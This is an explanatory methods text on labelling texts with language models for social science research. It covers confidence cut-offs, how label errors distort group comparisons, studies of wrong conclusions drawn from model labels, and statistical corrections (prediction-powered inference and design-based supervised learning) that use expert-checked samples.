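The confidence cut-off for keeping a model's labels determines the trade-off between their accuracy and coverage, the share of labels kept. In *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026), raising the required probability from 0.4 to 0.9 increased accuracy on the kept labels from 80–87% to 85–92%, depending on the level, but reduced coverage. Those classifiers sort images, so the figures don't carry over to text. A project has to set the cut-off on its own development texts because the same stated confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different language models. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* replaces the model's own confidence with an estimate, trained on labelled cases, of whether its answer is right at each level.

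*Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025), also about images, compares this confidence rule with one that stops only when the answers at different levels contradict each other. The confidence rule often stopped too early, because similar classes split the probability between them. A project could use the contradiction rule by asking a language model about each level separately. The rule wouldn't work with a flat prompt, because the upper levels are then derived from the leaf and can't contradict it.

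Stopping at a broader category doesn't help when a model can't tell bookkeepers from accounting clerks, because their codes differ from the first digit. A person has to code those entries. Shares calculated only from the texts with full codes are also misleading, because hard occupations are left out more often than easy ones.

### How label errors change later results

Many projects use the labels to calculate a statistic, such as a difference between two parties. Labeling errors usually shrink that difference if they occur at the same rate for both parties, but can create a false one if the rates differ. Suppose two parties each write 2,000 sentences, 20% of them about the environment, and a model finds 80% of those environmental sentences for both. It also wrongly labels 2% of party A's other sentences and 10% of party B's as environmental, perhaps because B writes more about farming.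 The measured shares would be 17.6% and 24%, a gap that is highly significant in a standard test.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to different conclusions than human labels. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models, up to GPT-4o, label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted the model's result as wrong if it differed from the human one in statistical significance or direction.

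The models led to wrong conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases, with small models doing worst. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, missed a real one in 32%, and reversed the direction in 4%. Sorting manifesto sentences into 46 detailed issues was among the riskiest tasks. Accuracy offered limited protection, since one task had a weighted F1 of 0.93 and still led to a wrong conclusion half the time. Neither high agreement among the human coders nor passing the alternative annotator test guaranteed a sound result.

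Researchers could also get almost any result they wanted by choosing a respectable-looking set-up. In 94% of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore ask researchers to register their choices in advance and report every set-up they tried.

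The 31% is measured against results from human labels, which are themselves estimates, and a *p*-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as an error. Error rates were highest near the 0.05 threshold. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so real tasks may be harder. Today's stronger models would probably make fewer errors, though GPT-4o did only slightly better than the best open models in the study.

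### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

Expert labels on a random sample can remove much of this bias. Suppose a model assigns a policy domain to 30% of all sentences in a corpus. In a random sample that experts also coded, the model assigns it to 28% of sentences and the experts to 22%. The model overstates the share by 6 points in the sample, so the corrected figure for the corpus is 30 − 6 = 24%. The experts' 22% alone would also be a fair estimate, but it ignores that the sample contains a slightly smaller share of such sentences than the corpus, since the model found 28% in the sample and 30% in the corpus.

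If a project corrects every code this way, the corrections add up to zero, so the shares still total 100%. A domain's corrected share also equals the sum of its codes' corrected shares. For a rare code, though, the correction may depend on one or two texts and can make the share negative.

The gain in precision depends on how often the model and the experts disagree. Suppose the corpus has 20,000 sentences and experts coded 500. In the sample, the model wrongly added the domain to 8% of sentences and missed it in 2%, which gives the 6-point difference. The 95% margin is then about 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the experts' labels alone. Matching the smaller margin without the model would take about 840 expert labels. If the model instead wrongly added the domain to 14% and missed it in 8%, the difference would still be 6 points, but the margin would grow to 4.1. The researcher would then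 do better to use the experts' labels alone.

### Two methods for regressions

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference (PPI). For a regression, PPI calculates the coefficients from the model's labels. It then uses the checked texts to estimate how much those coefficients differ from the ones expert labels would give, and subtracts the difference.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), the subject of *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), replaces each label with a corrected value:

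*ỹ* = *g* + (*r*/*π*) × (*y* − *g*)

Here *y* is the expert's label (1 or 0), *r* is 1 if an expert checked the text and 0 if not, and *π* is the probability that the text was chosen for checking. *g* is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the model's label and other known facts about the text. The prediction comes from a small program trained on checked texts, excluding the one whose label it is predicting.

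If experts check 100 random texts out of 10,000, each text's chance of being checked, *π*, is 0.01. An unchecked text with a prediction of 0.3 keeps the value 0.3. If an expert checks it and says yes, its value becomes 0.3 + 0.7/0.01 = 70.3. If the expert says no, its value becomes 0.3 − 0.3/0.01 = −29.7. These values make no sense for a single text, but over repeated random samples they average out to the expert labels. A poor prediction makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

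PPI and DSL both assume the experts are right. Basic PPI also assumes the checked texts are a random sample from the same corpus. DSL lets some texts have a higher chance of being checked than others, but the researcher has to know each chance, and none may be zero. Checking only the texts a model is unsure about breaks this rule. A related method, confidence-driven inference, favours texts where the model is likely to be wrong but also chooses some at random from the whole corpus.

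In the two-party example, a single correction for both parties would leave the false gap in place. The sample has to include enough sentences from each party to measure the difference in error rates.

### Do the corrections beat expert labels alone?

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared PPI and DSL on four collections of text, with labels from an older classifier and three language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They calculated regression coefficients using expert labels for every text, then checked how close each method came to those coefficients with far fewer expert labels. On average, both methods came closer than the same number of expert labels alone, and DSL usually did best. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL did worse than expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain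 why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

*Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports an earlier, more favorable result. With 25 expert labels, DSL's confidence intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on all 17 tasks. But these intervals were for a category's share, which is easier to estimate than a regression coefficient, and 86% is still below the usual 95% target.

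Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. Using 100 random human labels and no model labels, they found false differences in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 38% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. The corrections also reduced false differences, but they raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing. Using 1,000 human labels alone, they drew wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used model labels.

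One study judged success by distance from the right coefficient, and the other by whether a result crossed the significance threshold. The size of the collections probably matters as well. Most of Baumann and colleagues' datasets had under 10,000 texts, and some only a few hundred, so their human samples could cover up to 70% of a dataset. In such cases, model labels for the remaining texts can't add much. They are more useful when experts can read only a tiny part of the corpus.

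### When the experts are unsure too

The corrections move estimates towards the experts' labels, so they also pass on the experts' mistakes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends DSL to projects in which two coders label a sample and a senior expert reviews part of it. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations with 50,000 texts, a tenth of which had human labels, its error was 10% to 17% lower than with the reviewed texts alone, as long as the coders' labels were informative.

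The senior expert has to review the disputed texts and also some on which the coders agreed, chosen with a known probability. Even then, the method estimates the labels the senior expert would have given every text, and those labels are correct only if the expert's procedure is sound.

### Is there any saving left?

For a small corpus, expert checking largely uses up the time that the model was supposed to save. If a project has 2,000 texts and needs 1,000 expert labels, the experts might as well code the rest, and a researcher who wants only the overall share of texts in one category may not need a model.

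Expert checking takes up less of the time saved by model labeling when the corpus is large, because the number of texts to check barely grows with corpus size. Pangakis and Wolken paid under $500 for GPT-4 to label about 75,000 texts. If an expert needs a minute per text, coding them all would take 1,250 hours, while coding a sample of 1,000 would take about 17. The project still saves most of the expert time, and it gets a label for every text, which an expert-coded sample alone can't provide.

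Detailed taxonomies need more checking. Checking twenty entries for each ISCO-88 unit group would cover more than a fifth of AsiaLymph's 36,000 entries and give only a rough estimate for each group. A project also has to check again if it changes its model or moves to texts from another country or decade. Many projects can check only the major groups and the few lowest-level categories that their analysis depends on, and would have to report the other lowest-level categories as untested.
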